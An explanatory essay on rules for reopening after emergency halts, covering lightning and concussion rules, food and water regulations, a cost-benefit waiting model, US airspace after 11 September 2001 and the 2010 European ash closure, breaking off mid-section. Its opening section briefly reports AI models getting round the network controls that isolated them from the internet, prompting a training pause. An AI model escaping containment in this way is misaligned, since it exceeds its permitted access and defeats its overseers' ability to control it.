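# Reopening rules after emergency halts: airspace, markets, health emergencies and isolated AI systems

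## What a reopening rule has to decide

A reopening rule settles when, in what order and on whose evidence people may restart an activity that an emergency made them stop. Governments close airspace, exchanges suspend trading and water companies tell a town to boil its tap water. A halt of this kind is an order or automatic rule that stops an activity across a whole system or a defined part of it, and ending it takes a second decision. Sometimes officials can make that decision within minutes using a formula written years earlier, but sometimes they have to work it out while losses mount.

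People who run computers now face the same decision. If an operator isolates a network or a data centre because an AI system acted outside its authority, someone must decide when the operator may reconnect it. Isolation cuts the machines off from outside connections, but they may keep running. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has met versions of this problem. In July 2026 its models got round the controls that isolated them from the internet, as OpenAI reported in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In September it paused work on its most capable models until it had confirmed that a gap in its network controls was repaired and had tested the system further, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

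### The six parts

A complete reopening rule contains:

- a restart condition, meaning a stated fact that must hold before the activity may resume;
- phasing, which is reopening in steps, by user, place, function or permitted range, with a check between steps;
- a burden of proof, which settles who must produce the evidence: those who want to reopen, or those who want to stay shut;
- a standard of proof, or how strong that evidence must be;
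- a decision-maker, together with a default: what happens if nobody decides, whether the halt lapses or continues;
- a re-closure trigger, a condition fixed in advance that brings the halt back after reopening has begun.

The rule for resuming school sports after lightning is one of the simplest restart conditions. In its *Guidelines on Handling Practices and Contests During Lightning or Thunder Disturbances* (2024), the National Federation of State High School Associations (NFHS), a US school sports body, tells staff to wait at least 30 minutes after the last thunder or lightning before play resumes. Any thunder during the wait restarts the 30 minutes. Staff can apply the rule by watching, listening and keeping time, without a forecast or instruments. The wait is needed because, according to the National Weather Service, electrical charge can linger in the clouds after a storm seems to have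 passed.

*Returning to Sports*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, phases an athlete's return after a concussion in six steps: ordinary activities such as school, five to ten minutes of light exercise, moderate activity, heavy activity without contact, full-contact practice, and competition. Each step typically takes at least 24 hours, and the athlete moves up only if no new symptoms appear. The steps are ordered so that an unhealed injury should become apparent during a light jog, where it does little damage, rather than in a tackle.

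The burden of proof can shift during a halt. Under the original version of *The Food Safety and Hygiene (England) Regulations 2013*, an officer who finds an imminent risk to health at a food business may impose a prohibition immediately. To keep it in force, the local authority must apply to a magistrates' court within three days and satisfy the court that the risk exists. Once the court makes its order, the burden moves to the owner, who must take "sufficient measures" to remove the risk before the authority will certify that the prohibition is over.

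These regulations also set opposite defaults before and after a court order. If the authority fails to apply to the court in time, the notice lapses and the kitchen may reopen, even though nobody has found it clean. Once the court has made an order, the kitchen stays closed until the authority issues its certificate. To prevent closure through neglect, the regulations give the authority 14 days to decide on an owner's application and require it to give reasons for a refusal. But if the authority misses that deadline, the kitchen does not reopen automatically.

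Drinking water is a good example of a standard of proof because the strength of the evidence is measured by counting clean samples. The New Hampshire Administrative Code's *Follow-up Testing for E. coli; Boil Orders* bars a water supplier from lifting an order to boil water until at least two consecutive sets of samples, taken at least 24 hours apart, show neither E. coli nor the wider group of coliform bacteria. A set consists of three samples or the supplier's routine number, whichever is greater, up to ten, so the supplier needs at least six clean samples. The supplier must also satisfy the state regulator that it has made all reasonable efforts to find and correct the source of the contamination, since clean samples alone would show only that the water was clean when they were taken. It must wait for the regulator's approval before lifting the order.

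Both sports rules include a re-closure trigger, but they differ in how far back people must go. If thunder is heard after the restart, everyone leaves the field again for at least another half hour. An athlete whose symptoms return stops, rests, consults a medical provider and, once the symptoms have gone, starts again at the previous step. This smaller setback is possible because the athlete was returning in steps. Under a rule without phases, the decision-maker can only carry on or shut everything down.

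### Reopening too early and too late

A decision-maker can reopen too early or too late, and people judge the two errors very differently. Harm after a reopening is visible and can be traced to whoever made the decision. The National Weather Service (2018) writes in a leaflet on lightning that some victims "were struck because they went back outside too soon", and if an official told them to go, everybody knows whom to question. The harm from staying closed a week too long is spread over many people who each lose a little. Nobody can see the mistake from outside, either, because no disaster occurs whether the closure prevented one or was unnecessary.

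Officials who answer for safety and lose nothing from a closure have reason to wait too long, while people who live off the halted activity have reason to reopen too soon. The National Weather Service warns that a desire to finish the game can lead sports officials to put lives at risk. It recommends a written plan, followed without exception, to prevent errors of judgement in the moment. It also says that the person watching the weather should not be the coach, umpire or referee, because they are too busy. The separation also keeps the decision from those who most want to play on. NFHS likewise assigns the decision to one staff member in advance and says that nobody shall challenge a person who follows the guidelines.

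The English food regulations also protect owners against unjustified closures. A local authority that closes a business by emergency notice must compensate the owner for losses from complying, unless it went to court within three days and the court found that the risk was real when the officer served the notice. The compensation covers only the days under the emergency notice, and the owner gets nothing if the certificate that allows reopening comes late.

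Some of the unequal treatment is justified, and the law of evidence offers a way to judge how much. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide how strongly a state must prove its case before it confines a person to a mental hospital indefinitely. The Court said that a standard of proof allocates the risk of error between the two sides. In an ordinary dispute about money, the claimant need only show that the claim is more likely true than not (a "preponderance of the evidence"), and the parties share the risk roughly equally. In a criminal trial, the state must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and society bears nearly all the risk. For confinement, the Court chose an intermediate standard, "clear and convincing" evidence, because a wrongly confined person stands to lose far more than the state does.

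The Court declined to require the criminal standard of proof. It reasoned that psychiatric diagnosis is seldom certain, so a state might never be able to meet that standard, and people who needed treatment would go without it. It also reasoned that doctors and family have continuing opportunities to correct a wrongful confinement. Both points apply to halts. If no evidence could meet the standard for reopening, the closure becomes permanent without anyone having decided that it should. A rule should also guard less against an error that someone can undo the next day than against one that nobody can undo. A day of needless closure is usually reversible, while a restart that releases the hazard may not be. It is reasonable to demand more proof from those who want to reopen because a mistaken restart could be severe or irreversible, but not merely because it would attract more publicity than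 a needless closure.

### When another day of waiting pays

A small calculation shows what waiting has to achieve. Let p(t) be the chance that reopening on day t sets the hazard off again, L the loss if it does, and c the cost of one more day shut. Reopening today carries an expected loss of p(t) × L. Waiting a day and reopening tomorrow costs c plus p(t+1) × L. The second sum is smaller, and another day of waiting pays, as long as

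[p(t) − p(t+1)] × L > c.

If L is $10 billion and c is $50 million, c/L is 0.005, so waiting is worthwhile as long as p falls by more than half a percentage point a day. In the hypothetical sequence below, the decision-maker should wait on days 1 and 2 and reopen on day 3.

| Day | p | Expected loss if reopened that day | Gain from one more day | Cost of that day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | $800 million | $200 million | $50 million |
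| 2 | 6% | $600 million | $100 million | $50 million |
| 3 | 5% | $500 million | $30 million | $50 million |
| 4 | 4.7% | $470 million | – | – |

Software engineers face the same problem when they decide whether a program is ready for release. *When Should One Stop Testing Software?* (2016) describes a 1988 solution by S. R. Dalal and C. L. Mallows, who treated testing as a series of decisions and looked for the stopping point with the smallest expected loss. *A cost-benefit stopping criterion for statistical testing* compares the failures in the field that more testing would prevent with the cost of that testing, which is nearly the same comparison as in the inequality above.

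The inequality depends on how fast p falls, not on its level. Time alone lowers p only when the hazard fades, as when a storm moves off. A hole in a firewall does not shrink with time. In such cases, waiting is worthwhile only if someone uses the time to repair or learn something.

Unlike a repair, an inspection doesn't make anything safer, but it lets the decision-maker reopen only if the result is good. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that a fault remains, that this fault would certainly trigger the hazard, and that a one-day test would reveal it. Reopening immediately carries an expected loss of $1 billion. The test costs $50 million, plus the cost of any repair days. If a repair would take ten days, the one-in-ten chance of needing it adds another $50 million on average. The inequality includes this gain only if p(t+1) is the chance of harm when reopening depends on a clean test.

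When p has stopped falling, further waiting achieves nothing, and the right decision depends on how high p is. If p is low, the decision-maker should reopen. If p is stuck at 20 per cent, the expected loss from reopening is $2 billion whatever the day, and waiting ten more days adds $500 million in closure costs without reducing it. The decision-maker then needs another way to lower p. Replacing the suspect machines, for example, might take twelve days, cost $800 million ($200 million for the replacement and $600 million for the closure) and bring p down to 2 per cent, which would reduce the expected loss by $1.8 billion. If no remedy exists, and the activity is worth less over its remaining life than the $2 billion expected loss, it should stay closed permanently.

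*Optimizing Waiting Thresholds Within A State Machine* (2018) works out when to change the remedy in a simpler setting. An unhealthy computer may recover by itself, or an operator can intervene, which takes a roughly fixed time. The best time to intervene depends on the hazard rate, here the chance that the machine recovers in the next unit of time, given that it has not recovered yet. The operator should intervene when this rate has fallen to one divided by the time the intervention takes. If a repair takes ten minutes, the operator should keep waiting while the chance of recovery in the next minute is above one in ten, and intervene once it drops below that. If the rate falls steadily, there is exactly one best waiting time.

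The comparison has to cover every later date, because looking only one day ahead can also mislead. Suppose p is 10 per cent and will stay there until engineers finish a repair six days from now, when it will drop to 4 per cent. Waiting one day would not lower p, so under the inequality that wait is not justified. Yet waiting all six days would cost $300 million and save $600 million. *Optimal stopping in software testing* (2003) derives a one-stage look-ahead rule, but only under certain conditions and for a certain class of loss functions.

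The larger difficulty is that decision-makers rarely know L or p. *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, warned in September 2026 that a swarm of misaligned AI agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If L is $300 billion, the threshold in the example falls from half a percentage point a day to less than a fiftieth of a point, and nobody can estimate the chance of a rare event that precisely. People who write working rules instead choose something they can count, such as minutes since the last thunder or clean samples in a row, and trust that p moves with it. How closely p follows that measure is then open to argument.

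The value of c also changes during a halt. An office can manage without its network for a day but may lose customers after two weeks. If c doubles to $100 million, waiting is worthwhile only while p falls by at least one percentage point a day. A higher c is a sound reason to reopen sooner, but it isn't evidence that the danger has shrunk, and a tired decision-maker may confuse the two. The threshold also depends on who bears the loss. In the original example, an operator who bore only a tenth of L would have a threshold of five points a day, and would reopen long before the people bearing the rest would want.

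The cases that follow illustrate different aspects of these choices. United States airspace reopened in phases after 11 September 2001, by airport and type of user. In Europe, the condition for restarting flights changed during the volcanic ash closure of 2010. Stock exchanges hold reopening auctions under rules fixed in advance, and these work within minutes. New York in 2001 and the London nickel market in 2022 were shut for days, and reopening them needed more judgement. At the World Health Organization, experts advise on ending an international emergency, but an official outside that group decides. Its 42-day rule for Ebola rests on a known property of the disease. When a computer network reopens after an intrusion, the intruder may still be inside. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the hazard was the AI system itself. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October 2026, according to The Straits Times'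 *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

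## United States airspace after 11 September 2001

On 11 September 2001 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control in the United States, cleared the country's airspace in about three hours. After hijackers flew two airliners into the World Trade Center, the FAA banned all civilian take-offs. A third airliner struck the Pentagon at 9:37 a.m., and the FAA then ordered every aircraft in the air, more than 4,500 in all, to land at the nearest airport as soon as practical. At 11:06 a.m. it suspended operations throughout the national airspace with a notice called Advisory 036. *Shutting Down the Sky*, an account by Dwyre from the National Archives, reports that the airspace was clear of commercial and private flights by 12:16 p.m.

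Officials had a plan for clearing the airspace but probably did not know about it. AIN (2007), an aviation trade publication, identified the plan as SCATANA, a 1971 guide to diverting civilian aircraft in a defence emergency. FAA staff improvised much the same steps on the day and retrieved the document from the archives afterwards. They had no plan for reopening the airspace. In *FAA Administrator Jane Garvey’s Remarks at AOPA 2001*, a speech to a convention of private pilots that November, Garvey (2001) said there was "no playbook on how to restore an aviation system".

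### Certifying airports one by one

On 12 September the Secretary of Transportation, Norman Mineta, extended the halt with two exceptions, which the FAA announced in *Airports to Remain Closed, Mineta Says* (2001). Flights that the order had diverted could continue to their original destinations, with only their original passengers and only after strict screening. Airlines could also move empty aircraft. Both exceptions addressed disruption that the halt had caused. Airlines could not restart their timetables until they had moved the aircraft and crews that were out of place, many of them in Canada.

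On the same day, the FAA's Command Center, which manages air traffic nationwide, announced a two-step recovery plan. First, each airport authority had to report to the local FAA air traffic manager that it had put the required security measures in place, and the manager would notify the Command Center. Second, once enough airports had reported, flights would resume, beginning with the diverted aircraft still waiting abroad. The Command Center gave no timetable (AIN, 2007). Because the restart condition applied to each airport separately, a slow airport delayed only its own passengers.

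Before a terminal could reopen, staff had to clear everyone out and search it thoroughly, and they had to search every aircraft before passengers boarded. Airports had to end check-in at the kerb and at hotels, keep people without tickets out of the boarding areas, and watch vehicles near the terminals more closely. They also had to enforce a ban on all knives, as PBS NewsHour reported in *U.S. Airspace Reopened on Case-by-Case Basis* (2001).

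Mineta reopened the airspace to commercial aviation at 11:00 a.m. Eastern time on 13 September, 49 hours after the order to land. He had met through the previous day and night with the White House, Garvey, airline leaders, and intelligence and law enforcement officials. He called the decision good news for the economy, in a week when the New York Stock Exchange was also closed, but warned that airports would reopen "on a case-by-case basis". The Command Center's first public list of certified airports had 52 entries and grew to at least 200 within three hours.

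Traffic recovered much more slowly than the list grew. By 4:30 that afternoon 250 commercial aircraft were aloft, about one-eighteenth of the number of aircraft flying when the order to land went out. Flight International, a trade magazine, put the normal level at about 40,000 departures a day and expected the recovery to take days. Logan airport in Boston, where two of the hijacked flights had started, was still closed. Foreign airlines could not fly to the United States "until they demonstrate that they meet the new stringent security measures", the FAA said. Cargo airlines could fly, but passenger aircraft could not carry mail or cargo, and the ban on mail and parcels lasted until 16 September.

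Part of the shortfall came from lost demand, which a reopening rule can't restore, rather than from certification. On 15 September Continental Airlines announced that it would cut its long-term schedule by 20 per cent and lay off as many as 12,000 people, a fifth of its workforce.

In the first reversal, FAA again suspended flights to the New York City airports hours after the reopening because of activity by the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), which would give no details, according to McAlary (2001), in *U-S Aviation Reopened*, a Voice of America report. FAA had not published what would trigger another closure, so airlines and passengers could not have known what to expect. But because the country had reopened airport by airport, FAA could close the airports in one city while flights continued elsewhere.

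### Why small aircraft waited longer

General aviation, meaning all civilian flying except scheduled airline service, resumed over the following three months. It includes private aircraft, crop dusters, flying schools and news helicopters. The table shows the main steps for all users. Most of its entries come from FAA press releases and *GA Remembers 9/11*, a chronology by the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), which lobbies for private pilots.

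| Date in 2001 | Who could fly again | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September | Diverted airliners; empty airliners | Original passengers only |
| 13 September | US airlines and air taxis | Certified airports only |
| 14 September | Crop dusters; private aircraft on instrument flights | For private aircraft, nothing within 25 nautical miles (46 km) of Kennedy airport in New York or Reagan National in Washington |
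| 19 September | Private aircraft on visual flights | Outside the airspace around 30 major cities; no training, sightseeing or banner towing |
| 22 September | Most flight training | Non-jet aircraft under 12,500 pounds (5.7 tonnes) |
| 4 October | Airlines at Reagan National | A few routes |
| 15–17 October | Visual flights around 15 of the 30 cities | Aircraft with a transponder, or a waiver |
| 22–24 October | Visual flights around 12 more | The same |
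| 19 December | Visual flights around the 30 cities under normal rules | Smaller zones at Boston, New York and Washington |

The step from instrument to visual flights mattered because about 90 per cent of private planes fly visually, according to the Los Angeles Times (2001), so most private flying was still illegal after 14 September. Under instrument flight rules, a pilot files a flight plan and flies under the direction of controllers. Under visual flight rules, the pilot navigates by looking out of the window and, away from major airports, usually doesn't talk to controllers.

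Garvey explained the delay to the pilots in her November speech. Airlines flew about 7,000 aircraft from some 400 airports under defined procedures, and the FAA could station guards and conduct searches at the departure points. Private owners had more than 200,000 aircraft, and the authorities often did not know who was flying one, or where. She said intelligence agencies saw general aviation as "the least-managed and potentially largest fleet of weapons in the United States". Fighter pilots on patrol also wanted to tell friend from foe, which was easier with hard-to-identify aircraft on the ground.

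Pilots could reply that the hijackers had used airliners, and that a light aircraft carries far less fuel and weight. In January 2002 a 15-year-old student pilot flew a Cessna into an office tower in Tampa, Florida, killing only himself. The crash supports both sides, since it showed that anyone with a key could fly a small plane into a building, but it did little damage. Garvey's scenario, a stolen plane loaded with explosives, would do more harm but also require more of the attacker. The FAA and the security agencies first reopened the kinds of flying they could check, and gave less weight to how much damage each kind of aircraft could do.

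The burden of proof also fell differently on the two groups. An airport manager had a list of measures to carry out, which could be done in a day, and could then report compliance, while a private pilot had no such list. Garvey said that FAA had to demonstrate that its measures were safe, addressed the known threats and met security requirements before it could bring private flying back step by step. Pilots therefore depended on FAA to argue their case to the security agencies. AOPA stationed a vice president, Melissa Rudinger, at FAA headquarters for about six weeks, where she was the only representative from outside government.

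The FAA and the security agencies also had different priorities. Garvey said that idle aircraft went "against the grain" of everyone who worked at the FAA, and that the security agencies thought only about national security, not livelihoods.

Mineta's first attempt to reopen private flying failed. According to AIN's log, he announced on 13 September that general aviation could resume at 11:00 a.m. along with the airlines, then reversed the decision at about 11:00 a.m. because of concerns at the FBI and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). He had consulted intelligence and law enforcement officials through the night, so the objection may have come late or may not have reached him before the announcement. Some broadcasters still reported that day that private flights had resumed.

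Crop dusters had the most erratic return. The FAA cleared them on 14 September and, by AIN's account, grounded them again with immediate effect late on 16 September. AOPA lists them as permitted again on 18 September. On 23 September the FAA banned them again, citing national security, and extended the ban to any flight by an aircraft equipped for agricultural work. Officials were still learning about the plot as they reopened the airspace, and Garvey later said that the attackers had tried to buy agricultural aircraft.

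### Reagan National

Reagan National, the airport nearest the centre of Washington, stayed closed to passengers for more than three weeks because of its location. Searches satisfied officials at other airports, but Reagan National is so close to the White House, the Capitol and the Pentagon that air defences would have very little time to respond if hijackers took over an aircraft there.

The FAA at first allowed aircraft to leave the closed area but not to enter it. On 15 September it opened a three-hour window for some of the aircraft stranded inside to leave, and it planned longer windows for the next two days. The departing aircraft could not carry passengers, and they had to fly on instruments and depart to the south.

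The closure was costing the region money, and members of Congress and local officials pressed President George W. Bush to reopen the airport, which employed over 10,000 people and, by the airport authority's estimate, brought $2.4 billion a year into the local economy. Bush announced the reopening on 2 October, saying the government could assure the American public "as best we can" that it had taken the necessary precautions.

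The terms for reopening Reagan National went well beyond those for other airports. PBS NewsHour's *Reagan National Airport to Reopen Thursday* (2001) reported them from a White House fact sheet. Shuttle flights to New York and Boston would start on 4 October. Flights to Atlanta, Chicago, Dallas, Minneapolis, Newark and Pittsburgh would follow once officials were confident that security measures were in place. For about three weeks, only six airlines could use the airport, and only on these routes. A second phase of 30 to 45 days would add ten cities and bring the airport to just over half of its former traffic.

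Airlines could fly only between 7 a.m. and 10 p.m., using aircraft no larger than a Boeing 737 and with no more than 156 seats. They also had to stop using the approach along the Potomac, which kept noise away from houses but passed close to the White House, the Capitol, the Pentagon and the CIA. Passengers went through two checkpoints and showed identification twice. The limits on routes and aircraft size addressed a problem that screening could not solve, by reducing the number and size of aircraft near the capital and making an unusual flight path easier to notice.

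The first phase lasted about as long as planned, but the second was larger. On 18 October Mineta announced that flights to 18 more cities would start on 26 October, instead of the ten in the plan. According to Chan's *Restrictions and Regulations*, a history published by the FAA, private aircraft had to wait until 2005, when federal officials allowed 48 flights a day, each with an armed guard on board.

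### What the certificates proved

Each airport on the Command Center's list had certified that its new procedures were in place. Nobody could have certified that no attackers remained. By mid-September investigators believed that they had identified most of the hijackers, who were dead, but they did not know whether others were waiting. If the rule had required proof that there were no others, the airlines would have stayed on the ground indefinitely.

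The FAA's published standard was more modest. In *Statement of Jane F. Garvey, Administrator of the Federal Aviation Administration*, Garvey told a Senate committee in November that officials widened access only after they agreed that the extra safeguards were "sufficient to meet the identified level of threat". This was a standard of proof of a kind, but it depended on agencies agreeing about intelligence that outsiders could not see, so airlines and pilots could not check how strictly the agencies applied it.

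The speed of certification suggests that it rested on little evidence. At least 148 airports joined the list in three hours on 13 September. In that time the FAA could learn that managers had searched their terminals and closed their kerb-side desks, but not whether screeners would find a knife.

Some officials were already questioning whether aviation security was adequate. At a joint hearing of two congressional subcommittees on 20 September, a week after flights had resumed, Senator Patty Murray said one of her two questions was "Is it safe to fly today". The hearing record, the U.S. Congress's *Airline Security* (2002), includes testimony from the General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, with headings on weaknesses in airport access controls and screeners' inadequate detection of dangerous objects. On 21 September, the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector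 General (OIG) described long-standing problems in *Aviation Security in the United States* (2001) and recommended that the government consider making one body responsible for all aviation security.

A month later the government began to check what the airports had certified. Airlines had to hire screeners with proper background checks, and most left the screening to contractors. FAA audits found violations in the background checks of one contractor, Argenbright Security, at 13 airports, including Logan and Dulles, where three of the four hijacked flights had started. The FAA had known since January 1999 that the company's records in Philadelphia were false. On 12 October Mineta sent joint teams from the FAA and the inspector general to audit Argenbright at all 13 airports, and the FAA planned to check the screeners at every other US airport afterward. These audits might reasonably have come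 before the reopening, but that would have kept the airlines grounded for weeks.

Garvey told the senators that screeners were still failing to detect weapons. In response, Mineta had adopted a re-closure trigger, which the reopening had lacked. If the FAA found inadequate screening at a checkpoint, it would assume that the area beyond was compromised. The FAA used the rule at several major airports, where it stopped flights, emptied and searched concourses, and took passengers off aircraft to screen them again. The rule also put pressure on airlines, because a closed concourse costs them money immediately, while a fine arrives months later.

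The measures addressed more than one threat. The hijackers had boarded as ticketed passengers, taken over the cockpits and flown the aircraft themselves. The knife ban, cabin searches and air marshals (armed officers travelling among the passengers) addressed that method. The ban on kerb-side check-in was aimed at a bomb in a suitcase, which the attackers had not used. The most direct remedy, a cockpit door that an intruder could not open, was not ready when flights resumed on 13 September, so airliners flew with the same doors as before the attacks. Bush announced a $500 million fund for changes to aircraft on 27 September, and operators had until April 2003 to install reinforced doors.

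The absence of similar hijackings in the weeks after the reopening is weak evidence for the certificates, because such attacks were extremely rare before September 2001 and a few quiet weeks were likely whatever the airports did. The failed screenings are better evidence against them. Still, Mineta's decision to reopen on 13 September with partial protection, and to keep adding to it while people flew, is defensible. Two days had been enough to search terminals and aircraft for anything planted there. The remaining weaknesses would take months or years to repair, and a closure of that length would have ruined the airlines.

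In her November speech, Garvey said that the government was not pleased with how everything had gone and that the restrictions were probably not all fair, consistent or thought through. She said about 90 per cent of operations had been restored.

### Restrictions with and without an end date

Officials imposed new restrictions while they lifted old ones. On 20 September the FAA banned low flight near major sporting events and other large open-air gatherings. On 30 October, after an FBI alert, the agency banned private flying below 18,000 feet within 10 nautical miles of 86 nuclear sites. Garvey said the FAA had been about to restore normal rules around the big cities when the new intelligence arrived.

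The ban on flights near nuclear sites was poorly designed. AOPA reported that it closed almost 100 public airports, that the government's database omitted some sites and misplaced others, and that pilots could not plot the areas they had to avoid because the nuclear regulator would not release exact coordinates. But from the start, the FAA had set the ban to expire at midnight on 6 November unless an agency renewed it. No agency did, and the airports reopened.

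By contrast, FAA imposed the zone around Washington on 14 September "until further notice", so it would stay in force by default. By late September, according to AOPA's *9/11 remembered*, the National Security Council was pressing FAA to create permanent no-fly areas over every major city, professional stadium, nuclear plant, oil refinery and reservoir. The government had drafted a notice and was ready to send it to every pilot by registered mail, but it dropped the plan after several weeks of argument. AOPA credits its own lobbying, which it has an interest in doing, but Rudinger also says officials came to see that restrictions made for the days after the attacks did not make sense as permanent policy.

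Restrictions remained around Washington. In December 2001 the no-fly zone shrank to a radius of 15 nautical miles, which excluded three small airports but still included three others in Maryland: College Park, Potomac Airfield and Washington Executive/Hyde Field. These stayed closed to private flying for five months, except for a brief opening in October so that owners could fly their planes out. College Park, the oldest continuously operating airport in the world, lost more than $15,000 a day.

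In February 2002 the FAA let aircraft based at the three airports fly again if their pilots passed background checks and followed special procedures for every flight. Chan reports that activity at College Park fell by 92 per cent and that only 22 of its 90 planes remained. The airport's director said that officials called the airport open with certain restrictions, while his pilots called it "closed with certain exceptions". The halt had formally ended, but most pilots had moved elsewhere because the conditions for each flight were so burdensome.

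In February 2003, before the invasion of Iraq, the FAA widened the controls by creating an Air Defense Identification Zone with a radius of about 30 nautical miles. Every pilot in the zone had to file a flight plan, transmit an assigned code and stay in radio contact. Chan writes that officials set up no system to handle the extra work. Pilots got busy signals when they tried to file, controllers lost plans, and one pilot ran out of fuel and crashed while circling outside the zone, waiting for permission to enter.

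The FAA imposed an identical zone around New York in March 2003 and cancelled it a month later, after the Transportation Security Administration, the new federal agency for transport security, said the threat had fallen. The Washington zone stayed, and in December 2008 the FAA made it permanent as a Special Flight Rules Area, although most of the private pilots who responded opposed this. One clear reason for the difference is that the seat of government stays in Washington, and so does the risk to it. Twenty years after the attacks, Chan found that the same requirements for flight plans, identification codes and permissions were still in force.

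The effect of the restricted zones is hard to judge. They could not physically stop an attacker, but they may have helped air defences identify one if other aircraft stayed out. Pilots often entered them without hostile intent, so an aircraft's presence in a zone was poor evidence of an attack. GAO reported in 2005 that FAA had counted about 3,400 violations of restricted airspace between 12 September 2001 and the end of 2004, nearly three a day, most of them by private pilots. Some pilots had diverted around bad weather, some had not checked for notices, and some were already in the air when FAA announced a new restriction.

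The costs are also uncertain. According to AVweb's *…While Pilots Continue To Violate TFRs*, a business aviation association estimated that temporary restrictions had cost operators and businesses more than $1 billion, and GAO cited the figure without assessing it. At Congress's request, the U.S. Department of Transportation (2005) later estimated the documented losses of businesses at several airports around Washington.

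Nobody was responsible for regularly comparing these costs with the benefits. In 2004 GAO found that FAA had no written policy or procedure for reviewing whether indefinite flight restrictions were still needed. No agency had to show by any fixed date that the airspace around Washington still needed its restrictions, although airports had needed to show in September 2001 that they were fit to reopen.

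## European airspace after the 2010 volcanic ash closure

In April 2010 aviation authorities closed much of Europe's airspace because of ash from a volcano in Iceland. They reopened most of it within a week, while ash was still in the air, by allowing aircraft to fly through ash up to a fixed concentration instead of requiring them to avoid it entirely.

The volcano, Eyjafjallajökull, had been erupting since 20 March with little effect on aviation. According to *Characterization of Eyjafjallajökull volcanic ash particles* (Gislason, Hassenkam and colleagues, 2011), the eruption moved beneath 200 to 300 metres of ice on 14 April, and meltwater broke the magma into unusually fine ash that rose almost 10 kilometres and blew towards Europe. Aviation authorities had feared ash since 1982, when a British Airways 747 flew into an ash cloud over Indonesia and melted ash stopped all four engines.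 The crew restarted the engines on the way down and landed with three running.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, advised operators to "avoid, avoid, avoid" ash whatever its concentration, according to *A history of ash and aviation* by the UK's regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA). From noon on 15 April, NATS, which runs UK air traffic control, followed this guidance and refused to clear flights into contaminated airspace. More than 20 countries closed their airspace, and some 300 airports shut. At the peak, on 17 and 18 April, traffic was 79 per cent below the usual level of about 28,000 flights a day, FlightGlobal reported.

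The closures disrupted over 100,000 flights and 10 million passenger journeys between 15 and 22 April, according to figures from Eurocontrol, Europe's air traffic coordinator, that the SESAR Joint Undertaking published. The CAA's *Report of Proceedings* (2010) estimated losses at €1.4 billion for airlines, €250 million for airports, €200 million for ground handlers and €175 million for air traffic services, or about €2 billion in total.

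A rule of complete avoidance causes little disruption where traffic is light, because pilots can fly around the cloud without anyone having to measure it. Over Europe there was no room to do this. For years, scientists had asked airlines and manufacturers for a numerical limit on ash, most recently at a workshop in Chile in March 2010, according to a summary of a forum at the volcanologists' conference COV6. The UK government had also dropped volcanic ash from its assessment of major risks in 2009, as The Independent's *Government failed to act on volcanic ash threat, say MPs* reported.

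### Five days to agree a limit

On 16 April the CAA set up conference calls with almost 100 organisations, including engine makers, airlines, regulators and weather services, to find out whether aircraft could safely fly through a little ash. In a May 2010 briefing, released later (CAA, 2016), it wrote that the zero-tolerance guidance "was not based on hard scientific evidence". But it would not replace the guidance until the engine makers agreed, and on 18 April they asked for more data. Airlines cancelled around 19,000 flights a day on 18 and 19 April, according to *The Impact of Eyjafjallajokull's Volcanic Ash Plume* (2010), a briefing by IATA, the airlines' international association.

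On 19 April European transport ministers agreed to divide the airspace into three zones by ash concentration, although the engine makers had not approved flight through any ash. The next day the engine makers accepted a limit of 2 milligrams of ash per cubic metre of air. The Civil Aviation Authority's board adopted the limit at an emergency meeting at 17:30, and UK airspace reopened at 22:00.

The table shows how the rule changed that spring. The last column applied in UK and Irish airspace.

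| Ash per cubic metre | Before 20 April | From 20 April | From 18 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.2 mg | No flights in any ash | Normal flights | Normal flights |
| 0.2 to 2 mg | No flights | Flights with extra inspections | Flights with extra inspections |
| 2 to 4 mg | No flights | No flights | Flights for a limited time, with an accepted safety case |
| Over 4 mg | No flights | No flights | No flights |

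The shrinking hazard also helped traffic recover. Some airspace at the edge of the cloud had already reopened as the ash dispersed, and Gislason and colleagues report that ash production fell to between a tenth and a hundredth of its earlier rate after 18 April. But the Met Office (2010), the UK weather service, said on 20 April that the eruption was continuing and the wind was still blowing ash towards the UK. Three of the first flights to land at Heathrow that night, which the old rule would probably have grounded, reported a smell of sulphur, a sign that they had flown through or near ash.

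Airspace also closed again when ash exceeded the limit. Concentrations over parts of the UK rose above 2 milligrams between 3 and 5 May, and airports in Scotland and Northern Ireland closed again. According to the CAA's briefing, the new no-fly zones covered relatively small areas and were much shorter-lived than the April closure.

### The evidence for 2 milligrams

Several airlines ran test flights during the closure, but an undamaged aircraft is weak evidence if nobody knows how much ash it flew through. The CAA therefore arranged a test on 18 April in which a research aircraft measured the ash between Heathrow and Cardiff, and a British Airways 747 then followed the same route. This allowed engineers to relate ash density to damage, which the CAA (2010) noted other test flights had not done. Engineers closely inspected the engines of test aircraft before and after each flight.

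A few such flights still could not show that a limit was safe for everyone. If ash at some concentration damaged one aircraft in every thousand, ruling out that rate with 95 per cent confidence would take about 3,000 flights without damage. The same rate would damage 28 aircraft on a normal day of 28,000 flights if every flight met that concentration. The test flights also probably revealed little about the effect of 2 milligrams, because the measurements that the conference examined on 19 April showed only low-level contamination.

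The limit therefore depended heavily on the engine makers' judgement, and they had little data. Aircraft makers did not have to certify their products for flight in ash, and ICAO later described the values as "experimental thresholds". *Jet Engines and Volcanic Ash* (Clarkson, 2024), a presentation by a Rolls-Royce engineer, includes a chart that labels the 2-milligram line "A number agreed in 2010". By 2024 Rolls-Royce still had only ten in-service ash encounters suitable for quantitative analysis. Engine tests and sand and dust exposures brought its database to 25 cases.

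Experiments in *Volcanic ash melting under conditions relevant to ash turbine interactions* (Song, Lavallée and colleagues, 2016) showed that using sand or dust in place of ash overestimates the temperature at which ash begins to stick inside an engine. An engineer who relied on sand tests would underestimate the danger.

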